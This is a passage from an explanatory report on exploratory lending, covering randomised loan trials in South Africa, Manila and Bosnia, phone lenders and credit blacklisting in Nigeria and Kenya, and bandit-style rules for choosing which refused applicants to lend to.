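All the applicants had a job when they applied. By the time of the survey, those the program had approved were 11 percentage points more likely to be working than those it had rejected. They were also 6 points less likely to say that someone in their household had gone hungry in the past month, and 7 points more likely to be above the poverty line. Their household earnings were about 3,500 rand higher, or 16% of the median, though the results for earnings and poverty narrowly miss the usual standard of statistical significance. An index combining all the survey outcomes was 0.07 standard deviations higher for the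 approved applicants. If the loans had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

Karlan and Zinman think a $127 loan could have such a large effect because it helped people keep their jobs, for instance by paying for transport when something went wrong. The Center for Global Development's *The Other Shoe Drops* (2009) gives another explanation, which Karlan offered in conversation, that many South Africans had to pay for training a few months after starting work and lost their jobs if they could not borrow the money.

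The size of the job effect is still hard to believe. If being approved by the program raised employment by 11 percentage points, getting a loan must have raised it by about 21. But only about 24% of the rejected group were out of work when surveyed, so the loans would have had to prevent nearly all the job losses borrowers would otherwise have had. In answers to a separate question about job history, approved applicants were only 3 percentage points less likely to have left a job since applying. Karlan and Zinman point out that the two estimates' margins of error overlap. The loans probably helped some people stay in work, but the smaller estimate is more plausible.

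Both groups in the comparison also included people who borrowed. About a third of the whole sample reported getting a loan from any lender after they applied, and that share was only slightly higher among people the program had approved. The approved applicants took out more loans on average, with more from small lenders and fewer from banks and shops. The survey undercounts borrowing, because half of those known to have borrowed from the lender did not mention any loan.

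Mental health was worse on average in the approved group. Scores on a stress questionnaire were 8% higher and an index of stress and depression was worse by 0.15 standard deviations, though neither difference was quite statistically significant. Fernald and colleagues analysed the same answers differently and found that 17 of 109 people in the approved group had high stress without high depression, compared with 8 of 128 in the rejected group. Depressive symptoms fell among men but not among women.

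A software error had dropped these questions from about half of the interviews, and analyses of the small remaining sample conflict on whether women or men were more affected. Karlan and Zinman's index worsened significantly for women but not for men, while Fernald and colleagues found that stress rose more among men. The increase in stress is therefore better supported than any difference between the sexes.

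### What the lender earned

Of the 172 exploratory loans, 28.5% were still not fully repaid in May 2005, compared with 23.6% of the 1,405 ordinary loans to new customers. This difference could be due to chance. Nearly all of the unpaid loans were at least 90 days overdue. After allowing for staff time, the lender earned an average of 201 rand ($32) on each exploratory loan and 284 rand ($45) on each ordinary one.

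The lender could make money with more than a quarter of its borrowers in default because it collected 1,470 rand on each fully repaid loan of 1,000. Even if defaulters had paid nothing back, it would have recovered the money it lent as long as fewer than 32% of borrowers defaulted. The hypothetical lender with 50 old loans to newcomers broke even at a default rate of only 14.3%. A high interest rate makes exploration cheap for the lender because the borrowers who repay cover the losses on those who don't.

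The results also suggest that the lender was ranking its weaker applicants badly. Among people with low credit scores, 75% of the exploratory borrowers repaid in full, compared with 69% of those whom staff had approved in the usual way. This group had only 85 exploratory loans, so the difference may be due to chance, but it fits the managers' suspicion that staff were refusing good customers. Management considered the profit on the exploratory loans well worth having, but never acted on the finding because a bank holding company absorbed the lender in 2005.

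### The borrowers who did not repay

About 49 people failed to repay an exploratory loan in full. The lender pursued defaulters with frequent calls from collection agents, court summonses and wage deductions, and it reported them to credit bureaus. These borrowers could have been seriously harmed even if the group gained on average.

An average credit score can hide harm to borrowers who default. Two years on, people the program had approved were about 6 percentage points more likely to have a numerical score than those it had not, which made it easier to get a loan. Among those with a score, the average was almost the same in both groups. Karlan and Zinman take this as evidence against a debt trap, in which people keep borrowing to service old debts and eventually default. But the average would also be almost unchanged if default had lowered 49 of the scores by 40 points each and repayment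 had raised the other 123 by 16 points each. A 40-point fall would take someone from 629, about the sample average, to 589, and this lender rarely lent to anyone below 600.

The loans' effect on borrowers who defaulted is hard to measure from this experiment. Comparing them with the rejected applicants would mix the effect of the loan with that of whatever stopped them repaying. If someone defaulted after losing a job, for example, the job loss would have left them worse off even without the loan. The right comparison is with rejected applicants who would have defaulted if they had borrowed, but nobody knows who they are.

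A partial solution is to compare approved and rejected applicants who seemed likely to default when they applied. Karlan and Zinman did something close to this when they split the sample by credit score. The overall benefit was about the same for low scorers as for high scorers, and the fall in hunger was concentrated among low scorers. But among the exploratory borrowers, low scorers repaid slightly more often than high scorers (75% against 68%), so the split is weak evidence about how loans affect people who default.

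### The applicants the lender never tried

The South African results cover a narrow set of refused applicants. Staff excluded 47% of refused applicants as egregious cases before the program selected anyone. The program was then more likely to approve people with better scores, and staff refused 153 of the 325 people it approved. The remaining borrowers were people a branch was willing to lend to after reconsidering.

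The South African lender excluded the worst cases by judgement, which may be why its exploratory loans performed so much better than Monedo's. Monedo set its scorecard aside, and the default rate on its random loans was 27 percentage points higher than on its usual ones, compared with a gap of 5 points in South Africa. Excluding the worst cases is a rough way to limit how far below the threshold a lender explores, and it seems to have worked. It also means that the results don't show what would happen if a lender approved refused applicants entirely at random.

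The selective labels problem also arose within the experiment, because the lender never learned whether the 153 people whom staff refused a second time would have repaid. If it had lent to all 325, the default rate could have been anywhere from 15% (if all 153 had repaid) to 62% (if none had).

These applicants had confirmed jobs, and a year later only 13% of them lacked a numerical credit score, so they were not a group on whom the lender had few records. The trial tested whether the lender had set its threshold too high. A lender that knows little about recent immigrants faces a different problem, and some of the people it would need to approve to learn more may look like egregious cases to a loan officer.

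### Weaker results in Manila and Bosnia

In two later trials, lenders also gave loans at random to applicants they considered marginal. Karlan and Zinman ran one with First Macro Bank in Manila and reported it in 2011 (*Microcredit in Theory and Practice*). Augsburg, De Haas and colleagues ran the other with a large microlender in Bosnia and Herzegovina and reported it in 2012 (*The Impacts of Microcredit*).

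| | South Africa, 2004 | Manila, 2006–07 | Bosnia, 2008–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal applicants | 787 | 1,601 | 1,196 |
| Chance of approval | 25% or 50% | 60% or 85% | about 50% |
| Typical loan | $127 for four months | $220 for 13 weeks | $1,012 for 57 weeks |
| Yearly interest rate | 200% | about 60% | 22% |
| Bad loans | 28.5% not fully repaid | 7.4% written off | far more than among regular clients |
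| Household income | higher | no clear change | no clear change |

In Manila, a new scoring program gave each applicant a score from 0 to 100. It rejected everyone below 31, approved everyone above 59 and decided the others at random. It approved 1,272 of the 1,601 people in between, and 921 of those approved got a loan. The rest dropped out or failed later checks. As in South Africa, the applicants did not know that some decisions were random, and in Manila the loan officers did not know either. One officer found the program's files and altered both the decisions and the application data, so the researchers had to drop that branch.

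Most of these loans were probably not exploratory in the strict sense. The middle band contained 74% of applicants, and a weekly committee had previously decided the bank's cases, so we cannot know how many of these applicants the bank would have refused. The South African experiment denied a loan to nobody who would normally have qualified, but the Manila experiment may well have done so, and some of the 329 people the program rejected may have missed out on a loan so that the bank could learn.

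The borrowers in Manila ran small businesses, most often a corner shop, and the loans were meant to help them grow. When researchers surveyed 1,113 applicants 11 to 22 months later, the approved group had slightly fewer businesses and 31% fewer paid employees than the rejected group. Their well-being was slightly lower, by about 0.05 standard deviations, and stress rose among men. On the positive side, more of the approved group said that friends or family would lend them 10,000 pesos (about $220) in an emergency, and they trusted their neighbours more. They were also less likely to have insurance other than health cover, perhaps because they could now rely on credit.

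Several of these effects may be due to chance. The Center for Global Development counted about 275 statistical tests in the first draft of the Manila paper. If the loans had no effect, about 28 of those tests should have been significant at the 10% level, and 37 were. A later draft, Karlan and Zinman's *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* (2010), still reported higher profits among male borrowers, but the published article describes the evidence on profits as too noisy to be conclusive. This problem affects the South African finding less because the index of all outcomes also rose, so the finding does not depend on selecting individual results.

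The Bosnian trial is closer to exploratory lending, because loan officers chose people they would normally have refused. The officers told these applicants that they would normally be refused and that they had a 50% chance of a loan. Almost everyone who was offered a loan took it. Fourteen months later, borrowers were more likely to be self-employed and there was some evidence of higher business profits, but they did less paid work for others and household income had not risen. People without savings cut their consumption, apparently to top up a loan that was too small for what they wanted to buy. Teenagers aged 16 to 19 worked more in the family business.

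Augsburg and colleagues estimate that the programme cost the lender $268 per borrower, about a quarter of the average loan. The trial took place during the financial crisis, which raised defaults across the country. The interest rate also contributed to the loss. At 22% a year, a typical loan earned only about $130 in interest, so the lender would have lost money if more than about 11% of borrowers had repaid nothing. The lender did find some customers worth keeping, as 24% of the marginal borrowers went on to receive another loan, compared with 16% of regular clients who had first borrowed at the same time.

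## Phone lenders in Nigeria and Kenya: learning through very small loans

The Bosnian lender's experiment cost it $268 per borrower, partly because it lent each of them about $1,000. Phone lenders in Africa usually start with far less. They take applications through an app or a phone menu, often from people with no credit history, and a new customer's first loan may be only a few dollars. Customers can borrow more each time they repay, an arrangement lenders call a loan ladder.

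Suppose a lender makes first loans of $10, for a month at 15% interest, to 100 people it knows nothing about, and 30 of them repay nothing. It loses $300 and earns $105 in interest from the rest, for a net loss of $195. It then lends $50 on the same terms to each of the 70 who repaid. If five of them repay nothing, it loses $250 and earns $487.50 in interest, which leaves it with a profit of $42.50 over the two rounds. If it had lent everyone $50 at the start and the same 30 people had defaulted, it would have lost $975 in the first round.

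The first loan is therefore a cheap test, but its result can be hard to interpret. In Tanzania, borrowers defaulted on about 20% of more than 20 million digital loans, according to MFW4A's *How Regulators Can Foster More Responsible Digital Credit*. First-time borrowers with loans under about $5 were by far the most likely to pay late or default, according to CGAP's *How Regulators Can Foster More Responsible Digital Credit*. Some of them may have forgotten to repay, and might still be good customers for a loan of $100. *Digital credit audit report* (Gwer, Odero and Totolo, 2019) cites a Kenyan survey in which half of digital borrowers gave forgetting as the main reason for a default.

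At least two phone lenders, one in Nigeria and one in Kenya, have given small loans at random to people their usual rule would refuse. Most first loans on a ladder are not exploratory in this strict sense, because the lender's usual rule approves them.

### Nigeria: approval whatever the score

*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial conducted with a large Nigerian phone lender. The trial included 46,937 people who installed the lender's app between August 2019 and February 2020. The lender automatically approved half of them unless it suspected fraud. It approved the other half only if their credit scores, which it calculated from data on their phones, were above its usual threshold.

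Each approved applicant's initial borrowing limit was also chosen at random from five amounts, ranging from 1,000 to 13,000 naira (about $3 to $36). Loans typically ran for 28 days at 15% to 22% a month. The lender charged no late fee, but anyone who defaulted could not borrow from it again. Customers who kept repaying could qualify for larger loans, up to 200,000 naira ($528).

The researchers followed 1,618 applicants for about three months. Of the loans, 7% ended in default, but 23% of borrowers defaulted at least once. The second figure is much higher because each borrower took about three loans, and a 7% risk on each of three loans gives a 20% chance of at least one default. A ladder makes each loan safer for the lender but gives the borrower several chances to default. Only 9% of the sample admitted to a default when interviewed, so surveys probably miss many defaults.

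At these interest rates, the lender could cover its losses as long as fewer than 13% to 18% of loans went bad, even if defaulters repaid nothing. The 7% default rate is well below that, but it includes loans to people who would have qualified anyway. Björkegren and colleagues do not give a separate rate for applicants below the threshold, so the trial does not show whether the lender was right to refuse them. Automatic approval raised these applicants' borrowing by an average of $30 each, so the lender could lose at most $30 per applicant, on average, on the extra borrowing.

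In the trial, automatic approval raised well-being among applicants below the threshold by 0.281 standard deviations, on an index that combines life satisfaction with a standard depression questionnaire. Most of the gain came from lower depression. In South Africa, by contrast, approved applicants had reported more stress.

The Nigerian gain is surprisingly large. Björkegren and colleagues compare it with cash transfers, which produced an average gain of about 0.1 standard deviations, although they gave people around eleven times as much money and did not have to be repaid. Automatic approval raised the share of below-threshold applicants with any loan by 37 percentage points. If only those extra borrowers benefited, they must have gained an average of about 0.76 standard deviations, which is hard to believe for such small loans.

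People may instead have felt better because they knew they could borrow in an emergency, as the researchers suggest, or because they no longer had to ask friends and family for money. The estimate may also be too high. Its 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 0.49, and its margin of error is about twice that for applicants above the threshold, so probably only about 300 of the people surveyed were below it.

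Larger first loans made no significant difference to well-being. This is encouraging for a lender that wants to explore cheaply, because it suggests borrowers may get much of the benefit from a very small loan. Automatic approval had no significant effect on income, spending, savings, women's economic empowerment or the ability to cope with a setback. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that they can rule out large effects on these outcomes in either direction, at least over three months. The journal version, *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025), reaches the same conclusions.

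The final sample is 3.4% of the people in the trial. The researchers had hoped to survey roughly 4,000 people, according to their *Pre-Analysis Plan*. They sent nearly everyone a text message, but only about one in ten agreed to take part, and they reached fewer than half of those who agreed. Borrowers who had defaulted and were avoiding the lender may have been less willing to answer.

Björkegren and colleagues then dropped 439 people who had never received a credit score, typically because they had not opened the app. This removed 31% of those surveyed in the automatic-approval group but 13% in the other. An engineering error had delayed the assignment of some people to the other group, which may explain the difference. The researchers reweighted the data to allow for this, and the two groups were similar in age, education and other fixed characteristics. The groups could still have differed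 in ways the survey did not measure, such as how badly people needed money.

The lender often runs randomised trials as part of its normal business. After it had made its random decisions about applicants' loans, the researchers asked the applicants for informed consent to the phone interview.

### A Kenyan lender tests its own score

From April 2018, a phone lender with more than three million borrowers in Kenya randomly approved some applicants its credit score had rejected. It wanted to test the score and find out whether it could lend more at an acceptable risk. *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being* (Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024) describes such experiments as common practice in consumer credit.

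Chen and colleagues compared 5,023 of the randomly approved borrowers with 4,352 rejected applicants who had similar scores. They measured well-being mostly from phone data, such as the sums of money mentioned in text messages and the number of cities a person visited. Relative to the rejected applicants, the borrowers had 14.9% larger average transactions, had visited 9.4% more cities and reported 20.8% higher monthly income by their last application.

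The lender chose these borrowers at random, but the comparison is not fully random, because the main data cover only people who applied for another loan. Borrowers who had defaulted, or had decided never to take another phone loan, would be less likely to apply, so the results may leave out many of the people the loans harmed. Rejected applicants also drop out of the data once the lender approves them, which could remove people whose finances were improving.

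As a check, Chen and colleagues used data the app collected in the background whether or not someone applied again, and found similar effects on transactions and travel. This helps, but a borrower with debt collectors calling has a good reason to delete the app, which would stop the data collection. The Nigerian trial is a better guide to the average effect of a small loan, and it found no rise in income.

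Blumenstock, Park and Robinson reviewed the research on digital credit and found no study with statistically significant negative effects, but little evidence of consistent benefits. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit* summarises the causal studies similarly, but also reports descriptive evidence of debt stress, overcharging and predatory debt collection. The causal and descriptive findings can both be right if most borrowers gain a little and a minority lose a lot. A three-month survey in Kenya would also have missed some of the worst consequences, because lenders reported a borrower to a credit bureau only once a loan was more than 90 days overdue.

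### Lending first and learning later

App lenders in Kenya have gone through a learning phase in which they make loans and use the repayments to refine their models. The Center for Financial Inclusion's *It's Time to Protect Kenyans from a Digital Lending Laboratory* calls this experimental lending. Lenders had little other data because many customers had no credit history. They relied instead on call logs, contacts, locations and text messages, and did not check the incomes customers reported.

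In September 2018, Gwer and colleagues tested how easily a new customer could borrow. Nine research assistants, two of whom had never borrowed before, tried to register for 110 digital credit products and succeeded with 64. Thirty-nine lenders offered a credit limit immediately, most of them below 2,500 shillings (about $25). Some of the small loans hardly tested borrowers. Two lenders, Dolax and Upazi, charged 250 shillings to register and then lent 150, so they could not lose money even if nobody repaid.

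The Center for Financial Inclusion also criticises what the lenders' models learn. An algorithm that uses only repayment data cannot distinguish someone who could easily afford the loan from someone who skipped meals or borrowed from another app to repay it. Under the loan ladder, the lender then offers both a larger loan.

MicroSave's *Making Digital Credit Truly Responsible* (2019) has the fullest figures on how these loans performed, based on credit bureau records of 16.4 million digital loans made in Kenya from 2016 to 2018. Of these, 16% were non-performing, meaning more than 90 days overdue, compared with 5% of traditional loans. As in Nigeria, the rate was much higher by borrower than by loan, and 38% of digital borrowers had at least one non-performing loan.

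MicroSave also breaks the results down by year and type of lender. Most of the loans came from banks working with a mobile phone company, as in M-Shwari, which a Kenyan bank runs with Safaricom.

| Share of digital loans that were non-performing | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks working with phone companies | 26% | 27% | 6% |
| Other banks | 12% | 10% | 21% |
| App lenders | 0% | 10% | 29% |

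MicroSave suggests that better scoring algorithms may explain part of the steep fall in the first row. If so, the early losses produced useful information. But the records end in 2018, and some loans from late that year may not have had time to become 90 days overdue, which would make the 2018 figures look too good. The app lenders' results got worse over the same period as they made more loans, which shows that collecting repayment data does not guarantee fewer defaults. Only three app lenders reported to the bureaus, and most of the app lenders MicroSave asked did not use bureau records in their own decisions.

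### What a default cost the borrower

Lenders reported 2.2 million digital borrowers to Kenya's credit bureaus as defaulters on loans from those three years. Kenyans call this negative listing, or blacklisting. MicroSave counts 838,840 people listed for less than $10, which is 38% of the 2.2 million. It describes them as about half of those listed, apparently because its breakdown by amount owed covers 1.7 million people.

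Many people owed much less than $10. Business Daily's *Pain of Kenyans blacklisted for amounts as small as Sh100* reports that the credit bureau TransUnion found 316,455 people listed for under 100 shillings, or about $1, in a group of 600,000 cases. Not all of these debts began as phone loans. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Update on the Credit Information Sharing Framework* (2022) mentions listings for under 1,000 shillings that came from fees on closed accounts.

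A listing lasted five years, even if the borrower later paid the debt. Employers often asked applicants for proof of a clean credit record, and so did lenders offering larger loans such as mortgages. To clear their name, a borrower had to apply to the bureau in person and pay about $22, which MicroSave puts at a fifth of an average household's monthly income. Some app lenders ignored the listings, so a defaulter could often still get another small, expensive loan.

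Suppose a lender makes 1,000 exploratory loans of $5 and 300 people default. The lender loses at most $1,500. If all 300 later need to clear their names, they will pay $6,600 in fees, and some may already have missed out on a job or a mortgage. Lending $5 instead of $50 cuts the lender's loss by 90%, but a borrower who defaults still faces the same $22 fee and five years on file.

Gwer and colleagues report that only 30% of Kenyans knew that credit bureaus existed, so few borrowers could have weighed this risk properly. Since 2013 the rules had required lenders to warn borrowers a month before listing them, but MicroSave found that most did not. Some people were listed for loans that fraudsters had taken out in their names. MicroSave also found 213,642 negatively listed loans that did not meet the definition of non-performing.

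Repaying a loan often improved a borrower's standing only with the lender that made it. Gwer and colleagues' assistants took out about 40 loans and repaid them on time. If every loan had been reported to all three of the country's credit bureaus, the bureaus would have received about 120 favourable reports, but they had received only 30. The law required banks to report both good and bad repayment, but some failed to do so. Other digital lenders could choose what to report. A borrower could therefore repay an exploratory loan and have no record of it to show another lender, while failing to repay on time could leave a bad record for years.

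Debt collection methods added to the harm. The app OKash phoned people in a defaulter's contact list and asked them to pressure the borrower, and another lender, Kopa Leo, shamed defaulters on social media. For *Fintech for the poor?*, Kim and Duvendack (2025) interviewed Kenyan borrowers who described blacklisting, very high interest rates and mental distress caused by aggressive collection. These interviews cannot show how common such experiences are, but they show harms that would not appear in a lender's repayment data.

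### New rules for listing defaulters

In April 2020, Kenya's central bank stopped lenders from reporting defaults of less than 1,000 shillings, or about $10. If this threshold had applied from 2016 to 2018, it would have spared nearly all of the 838,840 people whom lenders reported for defaults of less than $10. The central bank also made a person's first clearance certificate free, which removed a cost for young people applying for their first job.

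Lenders must also give 30 days' written notice before they list someone, but a borrower's contract can shorten this period, according to *Analyse This*, a guide to the rules by the law firm Oraro. This weakens the protection for people who accept a phone lender's terms without reading them.

That month, the central bank also barred unregulated digital lenders from listing any borrowers and, because of the pandemic, suspended the listing of loans that went bad after April 1. The suspension ended on September 30, according to the Central Bank of Kenya's *Expiry of the Suspension of the Listing of Negative Credit Information* (2020).

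The digital lenders objected that the ban weakened customers' motivation to repay and made it harder to tell good borrowers from bad ones. Alushula (2021) reported in *Digital lenders cut credit to Kenyans after CBK directive* that they had nearly halved their lending. Their trade association said they had previously lent 2 to 4 billion shillings a month to four to six million people, which works out at less than $10 a person. The association had an interest in reversing the ban, and the pandemic had also hurt borrowers' incomes. But the objection has some merit, because a lender that cannot punish default may have to charge more or refuse more people. The Nigerian lender relied on a milder penalty, the loss of future loans, and 7% of its loans still ended in default.

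In November 2022, the central bank required every credit report to state that lenders should not refuse a loan solely because of the customer's credit score. But a lender can easily find a second reason to refuse someone.

By then the central bank could also license digital lenders, under a law that took effect in December 2021. It had licensed 252 of more than 800 applicants by July 2026, according to the Central Bank of Kenya's *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers* (2026). Licensing has not ended the complaints. The law now forbids lenders to contact a borrower's friends and relatives to demand repayment, but Zawya's *Digital credit improves Kenyans' financial health despite shortfalls* reports that some still do. It also describes a 30-day loan of 10,000 shillings to a trader, Valentine Amondi. Her lender deducted 4,000 shillings before paying it out, a charge of 67% on the 6,000 she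 received.

By May 2026, licensed digital lenders had made 8.37 million loans worth 150.56 billion shillings. The average loan was about 18,000 shillings ($140), though this includes education, business and equipment loans as well as short-term personal loans. The 1,000-shilling threshold protects people who default on their first, very small loan, but someone who repays several small loans and then defaults on an average-sized one will usually owe far more.

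## Choosing whom to approve: random, weighted and uncertainty-based rules

The phone lenders in Nigeria and Kenya chose exploratory borrowers at random. A lender that wants to learn as much from fewer defaults needs a rule for choosing which refused applicants to lend to. In *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) compared several such rules in a simulated bank, where researchers can also see whether each refused applicant would have repaid.

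### Five rules in a simulated bank

The bank handles 20,000 imaginary applicants in quarterly batches. (The paper has ten quarters in its text but eight in its list of settings. Eight would mean 2,500 applicants a quarter.) In the first quarter, the bank learns whether each applicant would repay and fits a logistic regression to the results. After that, it sees outcomes only for the people it approves and updates the model every quarter.

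The bank's budget funds a number of loans equal to 80% of the number of applicants who would repay. Between 60% and 80% of this budget goes to applicants the bank would clearly approve. The bank explores among applicants whose scores fall between clear approval and clear refusal. It sets aside 2% to 10% of each quarter's applicants for exploration, depending on the run.

| Rule | Who gets a loan, apart from the clear cases |
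|---|---|
| No exploration | Whoever the current model scores highly enough |
| Random exploration | A random draw from the uncertain band |
| Weighted exploration | A draw from the band that favours people with a higher predicted chance of repaying |
| Uncertainty-based exploration | A random draw from people whose 95% confidence interval includes the approval threshold |
| Counterfactual utility | No separate draw, but the bank trains its model to put a value on refused applicants too |

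Lee and colleagues could also bias the simulation against one group by lowering its incomes or its true chance of repaying, recording some of its repayments as defaults, or distorting its recorded salaries.

The three exploration rules performed much alike, and in the main results they hardly differed from no exploration at all. This may be because the first quarter of the simulation provided complete outcomes for about 2,500 applicants, more than Monedo got from its 1,967 random loans. A simple model with a few variables may not need much more data than that. If so, the first quarter had already removed most of the uncertainty that exploration is meant to reduce.

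According to an appendix, weighted exploration earned the most in nearly every condition, and both it and uncertainty-based exploration tended to leave smaller gaps between the groups than no exploration did. Weighting earned more because the uncertain band extends down to people with a 10% predicted chance of repaying, and weighting keeps most of the loans away from them. Ditrich's weighted draws at the Czech bank had the same advantage, but in both cases the lender learns little about the riskiest applicants because it mostly avoids them.

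The results are hard to apply to borrowers. The main text treats one group as the disadvantaged minority, while the appendix applies the bias to the other, so readers can learn from the size of a gap but not from its direction. The paper also reports differences between groups rather than the number of people who defaulted under each rule. A bank could close a gap by approving would-be defaulters equally often in both groups.

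### An objective that raises scores without evidence

When the simulated records understated one group's repayment, counterfactual utility left much smaller gaps between the groups than the other rules did. The main text says that this reduced profit little or not at all. But the appendix, which covers more kinds of bias, ranks the method as consistently the least profitable of the five, and as the least fair when recorded salaries were distorted. The main text's summary therefore looks too favourable.

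The method tries to account for the loans a bank did not make. Let D be 1 if the bank approves an applicant and 0 if it refuses, and let Y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if they would default. The bank gains g on a repaid loan and loses l on a default. Lee and colleagues define the value of a decision as

D × [Y × g − (1 − Y) × l] + (1 − D) × [(1 − Y) × g − Y × l]

The first half is ordinary profit. The second half covers refused applicants, and it counts the refusal of someone who would have repaid as a loss. Since the bank never observes Y for these people, the training objective replaces it with p, the model's own prediction that they would repay. But it also reverses the sign:

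D × [Y × g − (1 − Y) × l] + (1 − D) × [p × g − (1 − p) × l]

The lender in our running example gains 100 on a repaid loan and loses 600 on a default. With these figures, the two formulas give the following values for a refused applicant.

| Predicted chance of repaying | Value in the utility formula | Value in the training objective |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −40 | −460 |
| 50% | −250 | −250 |
| 80% | −460 | −40 |

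The training objective gives a refused applicant more value the higher their predicted chance of repaying. Training can therefore increase the objective by raising the predictions for refused applicants. Raising one applicant's predicted chance from 20% to 80% adds 420 to the objective, although the bank has learned nothing new about them.

Two things limit the effect of this upward push. The same model scores everybody, so the real outcomes of approved applicants constrain the scores of refused ones. The budget also roughly fixes how many loans the bank can make, so raising every score equally would not change who gets them. But the push acts mainly on refused applicants, so it can change the ranking. A group with many refusals tends to rise relative to the others, whether or not the bank had underestimated it.

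That correction is useful in a simulation where the records make a group look riskier than it is. It could do harm on the American platform that Coots and colleagues audited, where the risk model already seems to have underestimated default among Black borrowers. A real lender does not know in advance whether it is overestimating or underestimating a group's risk.

Going back to the sign in the utility formula would not help, because training would then lower the scores of refused applicants, again without evidence, and so entrench the refusals. The formula also sets the wrong threshold for approval. With our lender's figures, it makes approving an applicant worth 700p − 600 and refusing them worth 100 − 700p, so it favours approval whenever p is above 50%. The lender actually breaks even at 85.7%. A lender following the formula would approve somebody with a 60% chance of repaying and lose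 180 on average. This happens because the formula counts a missed good customer as a loss of l, when the lender has missed only a gain of g.

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues pointed out in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) that a lender cannot compute a term that depends on whether refused applicants would have repaid, because it does not have those outcomes. The smaller gaps in the 2026 simulation are therefore not evidence that a bank can learn about refused applicants without lending to them. Niki Kilbertus is an author of both papers.

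### Slot machines and regret

The exploration rules in the simulation come from work on bandit problems, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines can learn what each one pays only by playing it, and every play on a bad machine costs money. Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, treat lending as a bandit problem with two choices, in which the lender either approves an applicant, with an uncertain result, or refuses and always earns zero.

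The simplest approach is epsilon-greedy, in which the lender makes a small share of its decisions, epsilon, at random and the rest by its best current estimate. If epsilon is 5% and the lender uses a fair coin for the random decisions, it would approve 2.5% of the applicants it would normally refuse and refuse 2.5% of those it would normally approve. It can skip the random refusals, because it learns nothing from refusing a good applicant.

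Epsilon-greedy is easy to run and explain, but it is wasteful because it gives as many loans to applicants the lender has good reason to refuse as to those it knows little about. With a fixed epsilon, it does this indefinitely. Pacchiano and colleagues reduced epsilon to 0.1% over time in their experiments because the method's results were otherwise too poor to fit on their charts.

Researchers usually judge such methods by regret, which is the total reward lost compared with always making the best decision. Suppose 300 newcomers with a true default rate of 12% apply to our lender each year. The lender would earn 16 on an average loan to them, so refusing them all adds 4,800 to its regret every year. If the true rate is 25%, refusing them adds nothing, and each loan adds 75. A good bandit algorithm makes enough loans to find out which rate is true, and after that its regret grows very slowly.

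Pacchiano and colleagues use a simpler scale, on which a repaid loan earns 1, a default costs 1 and a refusal earns 0. If μ is an applicant's true chance of repaying, and a is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, that applicant adds

max(0, 2μ − 1) − a × (2μ − 1)

to the regret. Refusing someone with a 70% chance of repaying adds 0.4, and approving someone with a 40% chance adds 0.2.

Regret includes only the lender's money. A default costs the lender the same whether the borrower recovers in a month or loses a job offer because of it. When a Kenyan phone lender lost $5 on a first loan, regret would have included at most that $5, not the $22 the borrower had to pay to clear their name. Regret also leaves out benefits to borrowers, such as the fall in hunger in South Africa. An algorithm with low regret therefore protects the lender while it learns, but may not be good for the borrowers.

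A lender could count the harm if it wanted to. Unlike the missing outcomes of refused applicants, the harm from a default follows a loan that the lender has made, so it can at least be studied. Suppose our lender valued the harm to each defaulter at 300 and added this to its own loss of 600. Its break-even default rate would fall from 14.3% to 10%, and lending to newcomers with a true rate of 12% would no longer be worthwhile. (Counting the benefits to borrowers who repay would push the other way.)

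### Two applicants with the same estimate

An optimistic lender aims its exploration at the people it knows least about. It approves an applicant if the upper end of its estimated range for their chance of repaying clears the threshold. Goodman and Flaxman's cautious lender used the lower end instead.

Rosa and Karl apply to the lender in our example. Rosa is a newcomer, and 10 of 50 past loans to newcomers defaulted. Karl resembles customers the lender knows well, who defaulted on 200 of 1,000 loans. Both have an estimated 20% chance of default, and a loan to either would lose 40 on average. But the 95% interval runs from 9% to 31% for Rosa and from 17.5% to 22.5% for Karl. An optimistic rule judges each applicant by the low end of the interval, so it approves Rosa, whose 9% is below the lender's break-even rate of 14.3%, and refuses Karl, whose 17.5% is above it.

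On the lender's evidence, Rosa is as likely to default as Karl. Her loan is worth more to the lender because the result could change how it treats later newcomers, whereas one more loan to somebody like Karl would change almost nothing. Rosa gets a loan she would otherwise have been refused, along with a one-in-five chance of defaulting on it. Much of the value of the information goes to the lender and to newcomers who apply after her.

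Under the optimistic rule, the lender stops lending to newcomers once the bottom of the interval for their default rate rises above 14.3%. If newcomers went on defaulting at 20%, this would take about 139 more loans. About 28 of those borrowers would default, and the lender would lose about 5,600. If newcomers defaulted at 25%, the lender would typically stop after about 50 more loans, with 12 or 13 defaults. If the true rate were 12%, it would probably go on lending and make money.

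These figures assume that the lender sees the result of each loan before it makes the next one. If defaults took a year to appear and 300 newcomers applied in that time, an optimistic lender would approve all 300. At a 20% default rate, 60 of them would default instead of 28.

Optimism relies on the fact that a lender discovers its mistakes only on the loans it makes. If its estimates of repayment are never too low, it never refuses a good applicant, so all its mistakes are loans to bad ones, and the data from those loans bring the estimates down. Pacchiano and colleagues add that overestimating repayment is not enough, because the errors must also shrink as data come in. This requirement is a useful test for the counterfactual objective, which pushes up a refused applicant's score no matter how much the bank already knows about similar people.

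Uncertainty-based exploration in the 2026 simulation is a restrained form of the same idea, since it picks at random among applicants like Rosa instead of approving all of them. Both rules need accurate intervals. A logistic regression's intervals assume that the model has the right form, so if a short credit file means something different for an immigrant than for a local teenager, the interval around Rosa's score may be far too narrow. The rule could then pass over the people it was designed to find.

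### Why a fixed threshold may never correct itself

Kilbertus and colleagues illustrate the need for exploration with a hypothetical new bank. The bank can see applicants' FICO scores, which are standard American credit scores, but does not know how each score relates to repayment. It expects to make money if at least 70% of its loans are repaid. To be safe, it starts by lending only to applicants who score above a high cutoff, then fits a model to their repayments and uses that model to set a new lending rule.

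When the starting threshold was 650 or more, the new rule was essentially useless. Although each simulated bank drew 10,000 scores, it had seen only people with high scores and had to guess where repayment would fall below 70%. Kilbertus and colleagues attribute the failure to how the data were collected, a problem that more data of the same kind would not fix. More lenient starting thresholds could lead to nearly the best possible rule, with a smaller difference between Black and white approval rates.

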